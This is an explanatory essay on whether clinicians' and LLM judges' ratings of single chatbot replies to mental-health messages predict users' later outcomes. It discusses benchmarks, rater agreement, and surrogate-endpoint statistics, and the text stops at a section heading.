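# Do Expert Ratings of Single Responses Predict Real Outcomes for Conversational AI?

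## What is rated, and what the rating is meant to predict

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer many messages from people who are depressed, frightened or stuck in a personal problem. To judge how well a chatbot handles these messages, developers and researchers often ask clinicians or other experts to score single replies. A single-response rating is a score based on one reply and the text shown with it. A company can quickly collect thousands of these ratings before it releases a model. Finding out how users fare over the following weeks and months is slow and expensive because it requires asking them again later. The practical question is whether the ratings predict how users fare.

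### From one message to a claim about a model

A woman posts a question on CounselChat, a public website where licensed therapists answer strangers. Her husband has wanted a divorce since she was diagnosed with severe depression. He said he would try, but nine months later she sees no sign that he is trying. He keeps changing his mind, and she cries every night. Today he told her that she has to respect whatever he decides, and she asks whether that is true.

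In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave this real post to several language models as part of a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, replied that the husband's wavering and his "ultimate decision to leave" showed a lack of support she didn't have to endure. It added that her hurt was valid and that therapy or a support group could help. One professional who read the reply objected that it treated the divorce as final. Another commented that "pity parties are not productive" and thought the reply was too soft on her.

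A rival reply might say that nine months of not knowing would wear anyone down, point out that her husband has not settled on anything, and ask who is treating her depression and how she is sleeping. A clinician reads both replies and gives Gemini's 3 out of 5 and the rival 4 (the numbers are invented). Four colleagues also rate them, and the five clinicians' averages are 3.2 and 3.8. The clinicians then rate replies to a hundred more messages. If the rival replies all come from one model and its average stays higher, its developer can announce that the model gives better support to people in distress.

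Each step is reasonable, but the woman was involved only at the start. Nobody recorded whether she read past the first line, whether she had an answer to the question about her treatment, or whether she was less depressed a month later. The clinicians' ratings are close to predictions of these outcomes, but the developer reports them as though they were the outcomes themselves.

### Rubrics, expert replies and forced choices

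Most ratings take one of three forms. In the most common, raters score a reply against a rubric, a fixed list of qualities or criteria. For CounselBench, which uses this form, Li and colleagues recruited 100 mental health professionals in the United States through the freelance platform Upwork and checked their credentials. Most were licensed counsellors, social workers or family therapists; ten were doctoral-level psychologists and one was a psychiatrist. The team took 100 CounselChat questions on 20 topics and paired each with answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as well as the most upvoted short answer by a therapist on the site. Five professionals scored each answer without knowing where it came from, for a total of 2,000 ratings.

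Raters scored each reply's overall quality, empathy, specificity (how well it fits the person's situation) and toxicity from 1 to 5, and its factual consistency from 1 to 4. They also marked whether the reply contained medical advice that only a licensed professional should give. Llama 3.3 averaged 4.29 for overall quality, GPT-4 3.28, Gemini 3.26 and the therapists 2.60.

That ranking only compares how well therapists and models write a self-contained reply of up to 250 words. The therapists' replies were informal forum posts from before 2022, chosen for the test by their popularity with forum readers. The models were told to act as a professional therapist and to assume that no further exchange would follow. A therapist who tends to ask a question first would do badly on this test.

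A rubric also reflects a view of what makes a response good. Some raters faulted GPT-4 for suggesting cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking therapy, because they thought only a professional should suggest it. In a second part of the study, clinicians wrote 120 questions designed to provoke particular faults, and other professionals judged the replies of nine models. In replies to the questions aimed at each fault, GPT-5 suggested specific therapy techniques 85% of the time and specific medication 47% of the time, the highest rates of any model. Its rates for coldness, judgmental tone and unsupported assumptions were each 15% or lower. How good GPT-5 looks depends on how one weighs these faults against each other, and only data on users could show whether suggesting a therapy technique to a stranger does harm.

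HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses a finer-grained rubric. It has 5,000 synthetic health conversations, each with its own list of criteria written by physicians. The model under test writes the next reply, and an LLM judge (a language model that stands in for a human rater) decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. Developers now widely cite HealthBench in the documents they publish with new models, but the benchmark has no label for mental health. For *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore had clinicians pick out the relevant conversations. The clinicians found 610, including 112 about mental health around pregnancy and birth and only 19 about suicide or self-harm. Of the 20 models tested, the top five were statistically tied, with scores of 0.61 to 0.63. The team warns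 against reading the scores as evidence that any model is safe or effective for mental health support.

The second form measures a chatbot's answer against an expert reply written by a clinician, which can serve as an answer key or as a competitor. CounselBench and *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) both used therapists' answers as competitors. Wang and colleagues showed 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists pairs of answers to CounselChat questions, one from a therapist and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Both groups rated the models' answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive. Yet 74% of participants said they would rather go to a human therapist if they needed help. Wang and colleagues say that nobody knows how such ratings translate into clinical benefit.

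In the third form, raters choose between replies or rank them. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and compared two popular human comments on each, including the top-voted one, with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters were teachers, personnel staff, fitness coaches, counsellors and people in similar jobs. The paper describes them as experts but notes that they may not technically be. Raters scored each reply on six statements, then ranked the four replies twice, once for overall effectiveness and once for lasting benefit, imagining that the person had followed the advice for several months.

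The models beat the Reddit comments in both rankings, and by more on lasting benefit. This comes closer than the other studies to asking about outcomes, but the answer is still a forecast by someone who never met the person, and nobody went back to the posters to check. The forecasts also moved with the question. In a follow-up, 49 raters compared versions of the same advice after a model had edited it. Human comments that a model had polished came first for overall effectiveness, while polished GPT-4o replies came first for lasting benefit. (The polish had nearly tripled the average length of the human comments, from 113 words to 317, which may have swayed raters by itself.)

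### OpenAI's clinician evaluation

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the best-known use of such ratings by a developer. The company keeps a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners, helped with an October 2025 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. Some wrote ideal replies, some gave general guidance, and some rated the safety of different models' replies.

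Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to compare the new model with GPT-4o, an older one. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired responses in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, 42% fewer in conversations where the user seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

"Undesired" means that a reply falls short of the behaviour OpenAI wants, as described in internal guides that outside experts reviewed. A reply should not affirm unfounded beliefs that may stem from distress, should support the user's relationships with real people, and should pick up indirect hints of suicide risk. In one sample conversation, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model answers that nothing outside them can do that, offers a calming exercise, and suggests a professional,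 a friend or a crisis line. A clinician can judge from the text whether this is sound practice, but not whether the user then calls the line or closes the app because the chatbot contradicted them.

The reductions are relative, and OpenAI's announcement leaves out the underlying rates. A 39% reduction could mean that undesired responses fell from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. The test conversations were deliberately hard, so the rates before and after the reduction would not describe ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

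OpenAI published automated scores the same day, and these appear to show a larger improvement. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model graded the replies, and the share rated acceptable on the mental health test rose from 27% for the August version of GPT-5 to 93% for the October version. But OpenAI had built this test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Almost any later model will score higher on such a test, even one that fails just as often on other cases.

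Later evaluations have moved towards whole conversations and a wider range of problems. In early 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended exchanges, which were in place before the company launched GPT-5.3 Instant. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published HealthBench results alongside simulated mental health conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes tests for risk that becomes clear only gradually. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a public benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies. Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated over 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and users in crisis. This work lets evaluators see more of a model's behaviour, but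 simulated conversations can't show whether a real user gets better or worse over the following month.

### What counts as success

Success can mean different things depending on how far from the reply one looks.

| Level | What an evaluator would measure |
|---|---|
| One response | An expert's score for the text |
| One conversation | Whether the chatbot stays safe and useful over many turns; how the user feels at the end |
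| One user, weeks later | Change in symptoms, sleep, work, relationships or use of care |
| A whole population | Rates of illness, treatment, self-harm and suicide among everyone affected |

The outcomes that matter here belong to the last two rows. Researchers usually measure them with short questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. On the PHQ-9, people report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine symptoms of depression, such as low mood, poor sleep or thoughts of being better off dead. Each answer scores 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 27, and clinicians commonly treat 10 or more as a sign of at least moderate depression. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions and a maximum score of 21. Both are cheap and familiar, and a researcher can give them before and after a month of chatbot use. But they miss a good deal, including whether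 someone has gone back to work or stopped seeing friends. People also score themselves, so someone may report feeling better because they expected the chatbot to help.

Outcomes at one level may not match those at another. A user may feel soothed after a conversation but be no better a month later. A chatbot that helps each person a little could still do harm across a population if it drew people away from treatment that would have helped them more. Small differences can also affect many people when a chatbot is widely used. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that share was the same in February 2026, when the company reported 900 million weekly users, about 1.35 million people had such conversations each week.

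### Correlations, standard deviations and trials

Suppose a researcher has an expert's rating of the reply that each of 500 users received, and each user's improvement on the PHQ-9 a month later. The correlation, r, measures how closely the two move together. An r of 1 means they rise together in a perfect straight-line relation, 0 means they have no linear relation, and -1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in improvement that is associated with the ratings, so an r of 0.3 accounts for 9% of it. If both measures follow a typical bell-shaped distribution, a user whose reply scored above average then has about a 60% chance of above-average improvement, compared with 50% if ratings and improvement were unrelated.

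Li and colleagues defend scoring empathy by citing research that links empathy to a good working relationship between therapist and patient, and that relationship to recovery. Even if both links are real, a rating of empathy may predict recovery only weakly. If the links had correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 (invented figures), and nothing else connected empathy with recovery, the correlation between empathy and recovery would be 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15, which is weaker than either link.

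Points on different scales aren't equivalent, so researchers divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5 and one group ends 1.5 points lower than the other, the effect is 0.3 standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. In CounselBench, Llama 3.3 scored 1.69 points higher than the therapists on overall quality. Individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 to 1.3 in the subset for which Li and colleagues report it, so the gap is well over one standard deviation, which is very large. But this gap measures raters' opinions, and the difference in users' symptoms could be large, zero or in the opposite direction.

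A correlation also doesn't establish what caused what. Someone with a mild problem may write a clear message, receive a reply that experts like, and recover in a fortnight regardless of the reply. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning people to conditions by chance, for example to one model or another for a month. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference is due to either the condition or chance. Researchers usually express the uncertainty due to chance as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value.

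### Three claims that ratings might support

People who cite single-response ratings may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Better response.** A reply that experts rate higher does more for the user who receives it than a lower-rated reply would have done. The direct test is to assign replies by chance and follow the users.

2. **Better model.** A model with a higher average rating leaves its users better off than a model with a lower one. The direct test is to assign people to models by chance.

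3. **Dangerous response.** A reply that experts rate very badly signals a real risk of harm. The test is whether serious harm follows such replies more often than it follows others.

The better-model claim can hold even where the better-response claim is nearly useless in practice, because one rating of one reply is noisy and averaging over hundreds of replies removes most of the noise. Averaging does not remove a bias that raters share. If clinicians consistently prefer warm, thorough, well-organised text, and such text does nothing for depression, more ratings only make the wrong answer more precise. Models also have effects that don't show up in any single reply, such as whether people come back every night instead of calling a friend.

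The dangerous-response claim depends less on fine judgment by raters. A clinician can see that nobody should tell a suicidal person how to kill themselves without being able to tell a good reply from a slightly better one. But serious harm is rare, so the claim is hard to check against real outcomes. OpenAI's October 2025 figures bear most directly on this claim, since they count responses that clinicians objected to in high-risk conversations. They are much weaker evidence of whether the average user of the newer model is happier or less depressed.

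### Why psychotherapy research is relevant

Psychotherapy researchers have studied a version of this problem for decades. They record therapy sessions, ask trained observers to rate what the therapist did, and compare the ratings with how patients fared. This work, known as process-outcome research, has both a rating and a later outcome for the same person, which most chatbot evaluations lack. It also covers many of the qualities in the chatbot rubrics. Wang and colleagues, for example, took their rating items from features that therapies of all kinds share and that researchers associate with a good working relationship.

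Therapy sessions differ from single chatbot replies in ways that could make ratings of replies either less or more predictive. Observers of therapy usually hear all or much of a session and can see how the patient reacts. Someone rating one reply has much less information, so if session ratings predict recovery only weakly, it would be surprising if ratings of single replies predicted it strongly. But therapists in research studies have typically had training and supervision, and may differ little in skill. When therapists perform at a similar level, ratings correlate weakly with recovery even if performance matters a great deal. Chatbot replies vary more, from excellent to reckless, so ratings of them might predict outcomes better.

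Chatbot users also differ from therapy patients, who have usually committed to weeks of appointments with one person who remembers them. A chatbot user may send a single message and never return. A model's bad habits affect millions of conversations rather than one therapist's caseload.

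## Whether experts agree on a good response

A rating can predict how a user fares only to the extent that it depends on the response. If one clinician gives a response 2 out of 5 and another gives it 4, part of the score depends on the rater. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different raters give the same response the same score, beyond what chance would produce.

### Agreement and chance

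The simplest measure, percentage agreement, flatters raters. Suppose two clinicians read the same 100 replies and label each one acceptable or undesirable. Each calls 30 of them undesirable, and they give the same label to 74. If they had handed out their labels at random, both would still have chosen "undesirable" for about 9 replies (0.3 × 0.3) and "acceptable" for about 49 (0.7 × 0.7), so they would have agreed on 58. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

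kappa = (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this example, the second clinician flags only 17 of the 30 replies the first one flags. The same 74% agreement would give a higher kappa, 0.48, if each clinician had flagged half the replies, and a kappa of about 0 if each had flagged 15%.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to measure agreement. It estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies rather than from differences between raters or from error. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

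Both measures drop when the replies hardly differ. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026), experts judged whether an AI playing a patient had kept to its script. They thought almost every reply had, so their ratings barely varied and their measured agreement was close to zero.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely psychiatrists agree when they rate chatbot replies. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 invented messages about problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis and suicidal thoughts. Some messages stated the problem bluntly and others only hinted at it. Three certified psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, going through the scales and practising on other replies. Each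 then scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written them.

| Quality | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of three averaged | Mean score, A | Mean score, B | Mean score, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
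| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.27 | 0.53 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

On every quality, one psychiatrist's score was a poor guide to the other two's scores. Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. Scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for replies about self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Disagreement was as high for replies about hallucinations as for those about suicide, so psychosis was also among the topics with the most disagreement. The difference between suicide and ADHD is probably not due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points.

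Interviews afterwards showed that the psychiatrists were looking for different things. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and was fairly generous to those that could not. B worried about replies that were safe but so cold that the person would close the chat and never try again. C considered how people from different cultures would take a reply, and wanted replies to remind users explicitly that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so C gave 332 of the 360 a 2 for boundaries. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. C gave a 2 for boundaries to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4.

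Jafari and colleagues conclude that longer training would not settle such differences, because one of the psychiatrists would have to give up a considered view. This explanation fits the boundaries scores very well but the harm scores badly. On both harm scales a 5 means no harm, so C's high scores mean C was the least worried of the three. But Jafari and colleagues read them as a sign that C saw more danger, and use them to support their account of C's philosophy. Most replies also scored well on harm, which would have lowered reliability whatever the raters believed.

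Three raters are too few to represent three schools of psychiatry, and all three trained in the United States. None of them scored the same reply twice, so some of the disagreement that looks principled could come from inconsistent scoring. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that the team also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting and found them almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. This makes it less likely that the original three were unusual, but the poll is weak evidence because it was taken at a talk about expert disagreement.

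### Why OpenAI's 71 to 77% looks so much better

The clinicians who reviewed GPT-5's replies for OpenAI agreed 71 to 77% of the time. That looks much higher than the Stanford study's reliabilities of 0.09 to 0.30, but much of the gap may come from how the two teams measured agreement. OpenAI counted how often clinicians gave the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable. The Stanford psychiatrists used a five-point scale, on which a 4 and a 5 count as a disagreement, and any two of them gave identical scores only 32 to 38% of the time. Collapsing the five points into two would have raised that figure.

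OpenAI's percentages also include agreement by chance. The company didn't publish how many replies its clinicians found undesirable, so outsiders can't calculate kappa. If they found 30% undesirable, kappa would range from 0.31 to 0.45. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair", which on one widely used scale means a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40. Clinicians might also agree more about ordinary conversations than about the deliberately hard ones in this test. The two results are consistent with psychiatrists agreeing somewhat better on a yes-or-no verdict than on degrees of empathy, but not very well on either.

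A much larger set of ratings shows a similar result. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether replies to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because they answered "met" 77% of the time, they would have agreed in about 65% of cases by chance alone, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.36.

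But these physicians did not differ much in strictness. Differences between them accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a rater like C, who marks nearly everything down on one quality, may be less of a problem in a large panel using narrow criteria. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13% where it was clear. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Psychiatrist B had similarly said in the Stanford interviews that a rater has to imagine who will receive the reply, and two raters may imagine different people. This problem especially affects ratings of single replies. Still, the lack of context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

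Experts can agree very well when the question is narrow. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two doctors read 95 simulated emergency-care conversations and agreed on whether the model had given in to the patient with a kappa of 0.94. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.77 for clinicians who judged how safely chatbots handled whole conversations about suicide risk.

Agreement can also vary a lot within one rubric. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two raters from a professional counselling programme scored GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts by people who were venting or wanted advice. Their agreement was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the person, 0.69 on how much it offered another way of seeing the situation, and 0.40 on how far it endorsed the person's own account of who was to blame. Because the sample was only 60 replies, the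 last figure could plausibly be anything from 0.04 to 0.64.

### What noise does to a link with outcomes

Unreliable ratings hide whatever connection exists between the quality of a reply and the user's recovery. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the correlation a researcher observes is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between a reply's quality and the user's improvement is 0.30. One clinician rates each reply with a reliability of 0.20, about what Jafari and colleagues found for empathy, and the symptom questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80. Measurement error multiplies the true correlation by the square root of 0.20 × 0.80, which is 0.40, so the researcher sees a correlation of 0.12. A study needs about 85 users to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but about 540 to have the same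 chance of detecting 0.12. Many studies of a sensible size would fail to detect the correlation, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the quality of the reply doesn't matter.

Correcting for noise helps researchers more than developers. Researchers who know the reliabilities can estimate the underlying correlation of 0.30 and learn something about what helps people. But a developer choosing between two replies has only one clinician's noisy scores, which correlate with outcomes at 0.12.

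The usual remedy is to ask more people. Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, for instance, merged two experts' ratings into a single score for each of 4,500 replies. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging ten raters' scores raises reliability from 0.20 to about 0.71, and the observed correlation in the example rises from 0.12 to 0.23. The Stanford figures follow the same formula, with a reliability of 0.20 for one psychiatrist's correctness score and 0.43 for the average of three. On this view, hiring more raters can make up for poor agreement between individuals.

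Kiana Jafari, the study's first author, rejects this. She told Stanford that having three, ten or a thousand experts makes no difference if they don't agree, because averaging their scores steers the model toward "no one's ideal at all." On boundaries, for example, A gave the reply a 4 and C gave it a 2. The average is 3, the rubric's score for a reply that has a partial disclaimer but is still a little too directive, and neither psychiatrist thought the reply was like that.

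Her argument is strong when a score is used on its own, for example when a developer blocks every reply below 3, but weaker when scores are used to rank replies. If every rater scores every reply, a rater who is always one point stricter lowers all the averages equally and doesn't change their order. C gave nearly every reply the same score for boundaries, so the average would mostly follow A and B's ranking. An average can also predict well without matching anyone's opinion. For example, the average of several economists' growth forecasts can be more accurate than most of the individual forecasts even if it matches none of them.

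Whether averaging expert ratings of chatbot replies works depends on what the experts disagree about. If A and B are both guessing whether a reply will get someone to see a doctor, their errors may partly cancel. If C thinks a chatbot should always declare what it is, however users then fare, C's rating is not a guess about an outcome, and averaging it with the others does not make it one. The average also depends on which experts were hired. Replacing C with a second expert who rates like A would raise the average boundaries score by more than half a point.

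Outcome data from a few thousand users could settle part of this disagreement. A researcher could check whether A's, B's or C's scores best predicted who improved, or whether the average of the three predicted it better than any one rater's scores. The Stanford data can't be used for this because the messages were invented and nobody received the replies.

### LLM judges as stand-ins for clinicians

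Few developers can pay ten clinicians to read every reply, so many use LLM judges. A judge can score thousands of replies overnight, and the same judge can score every new model. Researchers normally validate a judge by comparing its scores with experts' ratings, which can show at most that the judge agrees with the experts.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger comparisons of expert and LLM ratings, called MentalAlign-70k. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored nine models' answers to 1,000 counselling messages on seven qualities. The judges ranked the models much as the experts did for guidance and informativeness, with reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.95, but reliabilities for safety were 0.26 to 0.69. All four judges rated empathy higher than the experts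 did, by 0.58 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale.

These reliabilities come from each model's average score over many conversations, so they indicate whether a judge can pick the better model. Agreement about a single reply could be much lower. The poor result for safety is hard to interpret because the experts gave all nine models average safety scores between 4.46 and 4.96, which left the judges little difference to rank. The estimates are also very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.70 for the weakest judge, o4-mini.

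LLM judges can also be stricter than experts. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which covers general health care, a panel of LLM judges scored clinical safety 0.95 points lower than clinicians did. A developer therefore can't correct for lenient judges by subtracting a standard amount from every judge's score.

An LLM judge's choices between replies can come close to clinicians' choices. In a comparison of the two on safety, *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) found that the judge matched the clinicians' majority choice 71.6% of the time, while a single clinician matched the majority of the other clinicians 80.0% of the time. On overall preference, the judge agreed with clinicians at least as well as they agreed with one another.

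Chi and colleagues compared two newer judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, with the average of their two trained raters and found agreement of 0.63 to 0.72. On endorsement, the judges agreed with that average at 0.63 and 0.65, while the two raters agreed with each other at only 0.40. Chi and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the judges better than the humans. The average of two people's ratings is steadier than either person's, so a judge that tracks their shared opinion will match the average more closely than the two people match each other.

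The two judges also agreed with each other (0.75 to 0.78) more closely than either did with the trained raters. They could both be right, or they could share an error that the human raters don't make. In *SycoEval-EM*, for example, a panel of three LLM judges matched the doctors almost perfectly on whether the model had given in, but never used the label "avoidance", which the doctors applied to 5% and 11% of the conversations. Overall kappa can be high even when judges miss an uncommon category entirely, which matters in mental health because the dangerous categories are among the uncommon ones.

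Judges still look like a better substitute for experts than members of the public do. Chi and colleagues recruited 94 American adults online to score the same kind of replies. The public's majority vote missed 12 of the 30 instances in which both trained raters had marked some form of endorsement. The public also found replies written like a friend's about as helpful as those written like a therapist's, although the friendly ones took the user's side more often. Chi and colleagues suspect that such replies could entrench a grievance. Taking the user's side may also be what the user needs at the time, but the study didn't measure how anyone felt afterwards.

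### Agreeing on the wrong standard

Better agreement among experts would remove an obstacle to predicting outcomes from their ratings, but it wouldn't show that the ratings predict outcomes. For example, two people can agree perfectly on how many words a reply contains, even though word count may have nothing to do with recovery.

Careful groups have settled on opposite standards for replies to people with delusions. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, worked with psychologists and psychiatrists on seven yes-or-no criteria for unsafe replies to psychosis. Two raters without clinical training applied the criteria to 64 replies and agreed with a kappa of 0.80. Three LLM judges scored 0.56 to 0.75 against the raters' consensus verdicts. Agreement was nearly perfect on whether a reply failed to suggest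 professional help, but as low as 0.34 on whether it embellished the delusion.

Under the criteria, a reply should not challenge the delusion, because the user may look for evidence to defend it. It also should not give practical advice beyond a referral or encourage the user to keep talking. OpenAI's published example of a good reply, to the user who believed that aircraft were stealing their thoughts, does all three. It contradicts the belief, offers a calming exercise and ends by asking which part is most frightening.

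Clinicians advised both teams, and each team can give reasons for its view. A rater trained on the criteria of Reese and colleagues would reliably mark OpenAI's example down, while a rater trained on OpenAI's guidance might just as reliably mark it up. Neither panel's kappa measures whether the frightened user is more likely to see a doctor after being contradicted or gently referred. Finding that out would require following people who had received each kind of reply.

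## When a rating can stand in for an outcome

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later, separately measured outcome. A school entrance exam has high predictive validity if the children who do best on it also do best at the school. The rating studies described so far did not follow users, so they can't show whether their ratings have predictive validity. A developer who reports only ratings is using them as a surrogate outcome, an early or easy measure used in place of the outcome that matters.

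Medical researchers also use surrogates, such as blood pressure and tumour size, because waiting for strokes and deaths takes years. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20 to 78% of trials have a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. Its own definition requires scientific grounds to expect that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on how patients feel, function or survive. Researchers therefore need reason to expect that a drug that lowers blood pressure will also prevent strokes, not just evidence that people with low blood pressure have fewer strokes.

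Hormone replacement therapy is a well-known case in which cholesterol failed as a surrogate for heart disease. Doctors long assumed that oestrogen and progestin would protect women's hearts after the menopause, partly because the hormones lower cholesterol and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease. A large randomised trial then found that the treatment increased cardiac events. Statins also lower cholesterol, and they do prevent heart attacks. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) concludes that a surrogate that works for one class of drug can mislead for another, because the second may affect the body in other ways. Baker and Kramer, who wrote the paper, suspect that the hormones made blood more likely to clot.

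### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard. By his definition, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main criterion for this is that once you know the surrogate, knowing which treatment someone had tells you nothing more about their outcome. In symbols, with T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome:

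P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S), or Y ⊥ T | S

The second form is "Y is independent of T, given S". The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome, so P(Y | S) must vary with S.

For chatbots, T could be the model a person used, S the rating of a reply they received, and Y the change in their PHQ-9 score a month later. If the criterion holds, then among people whose reply scored 4, those who used one model will have improved as much as those who used the other, apart from chance. Newer versions of the criterion, such as the one in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026), compare people who were also alike at the start, for example in how depressed they were.

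Prentice's standard is hard for a rating of one reply to meet, because the score would have to capture everything about the model that affects the user, even what happens outside that reply. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes the standard as probably unrealistic even for biological measures. The standard is still useful for showing exactly where a surrogate goes wrong.

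### An example with two models

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 100 people to Model A and 100 to Model B. A clinician rates one reply to each person, and everyone fills in the PHQ-9 at the start and a month later. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone with the same model and rating improves by the same amount. All the numbers are invented.

| Rating of the reply | Users of Model A | Their improvement on the PHQ-9 | Users of Model B | Their improvement on the PHQ-9 |
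|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 4 points | 10 | 2 points |
| 4 | 30 | 5 points | 30 | 3 points |
| 5 | 10 | 6 points | 60 | 4 points |

Within each model, every extra point of rating goes with an extra point of improvement, so the correlation is 1. But Model B's replies have a higher average rating than Model A's (4.5 versus 3.5), while its users improve less on average (3.5 points versus 4.5), so a developer who chose between the models by rating would choose the less helpful one.

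Pooling the data hides the problem. A researcher who combined all 200 people, ignoring which model they had used, would find a correlation of 0.29, which looks like modest support for the ratings.

Prentice's criterion fails here because, at every rating, Model B's users improve by two points less than the other model's users. Perhaps Model B keeps people talking late into the night, and the lost sleep reduces their improvement by two points however good the reply was. The better-model claim is false, but the better-response claim could still be true of both models, since a user of Model B may well do better with a reply rated 5 than with one rated 3.

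Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, the treatment must shift the surrogate upwards across its whole range, and people with the same surrogate value must do at least as well with the treatment as without it. Switching from Model A to Model B meets the first two conditions but fails the third. A developer can check the second condition from ratings alone, but checking the third needs outcome data from users of both models.

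A surrogate can also mislead when it counts mild and serious cases equally. Baker and Kramer describe a trial of the drug finasteride in which fewer men developed prostate cancer on the drug than on placebo, but more developed the high-grade kind, which is more likely to kill. Counts of undesired chatbot responses have the same weakness. A new model could give 40% fewer undesired responses by reducing milder faults, yet give more of the rare responses that endanger someone.

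### Looking across many trials

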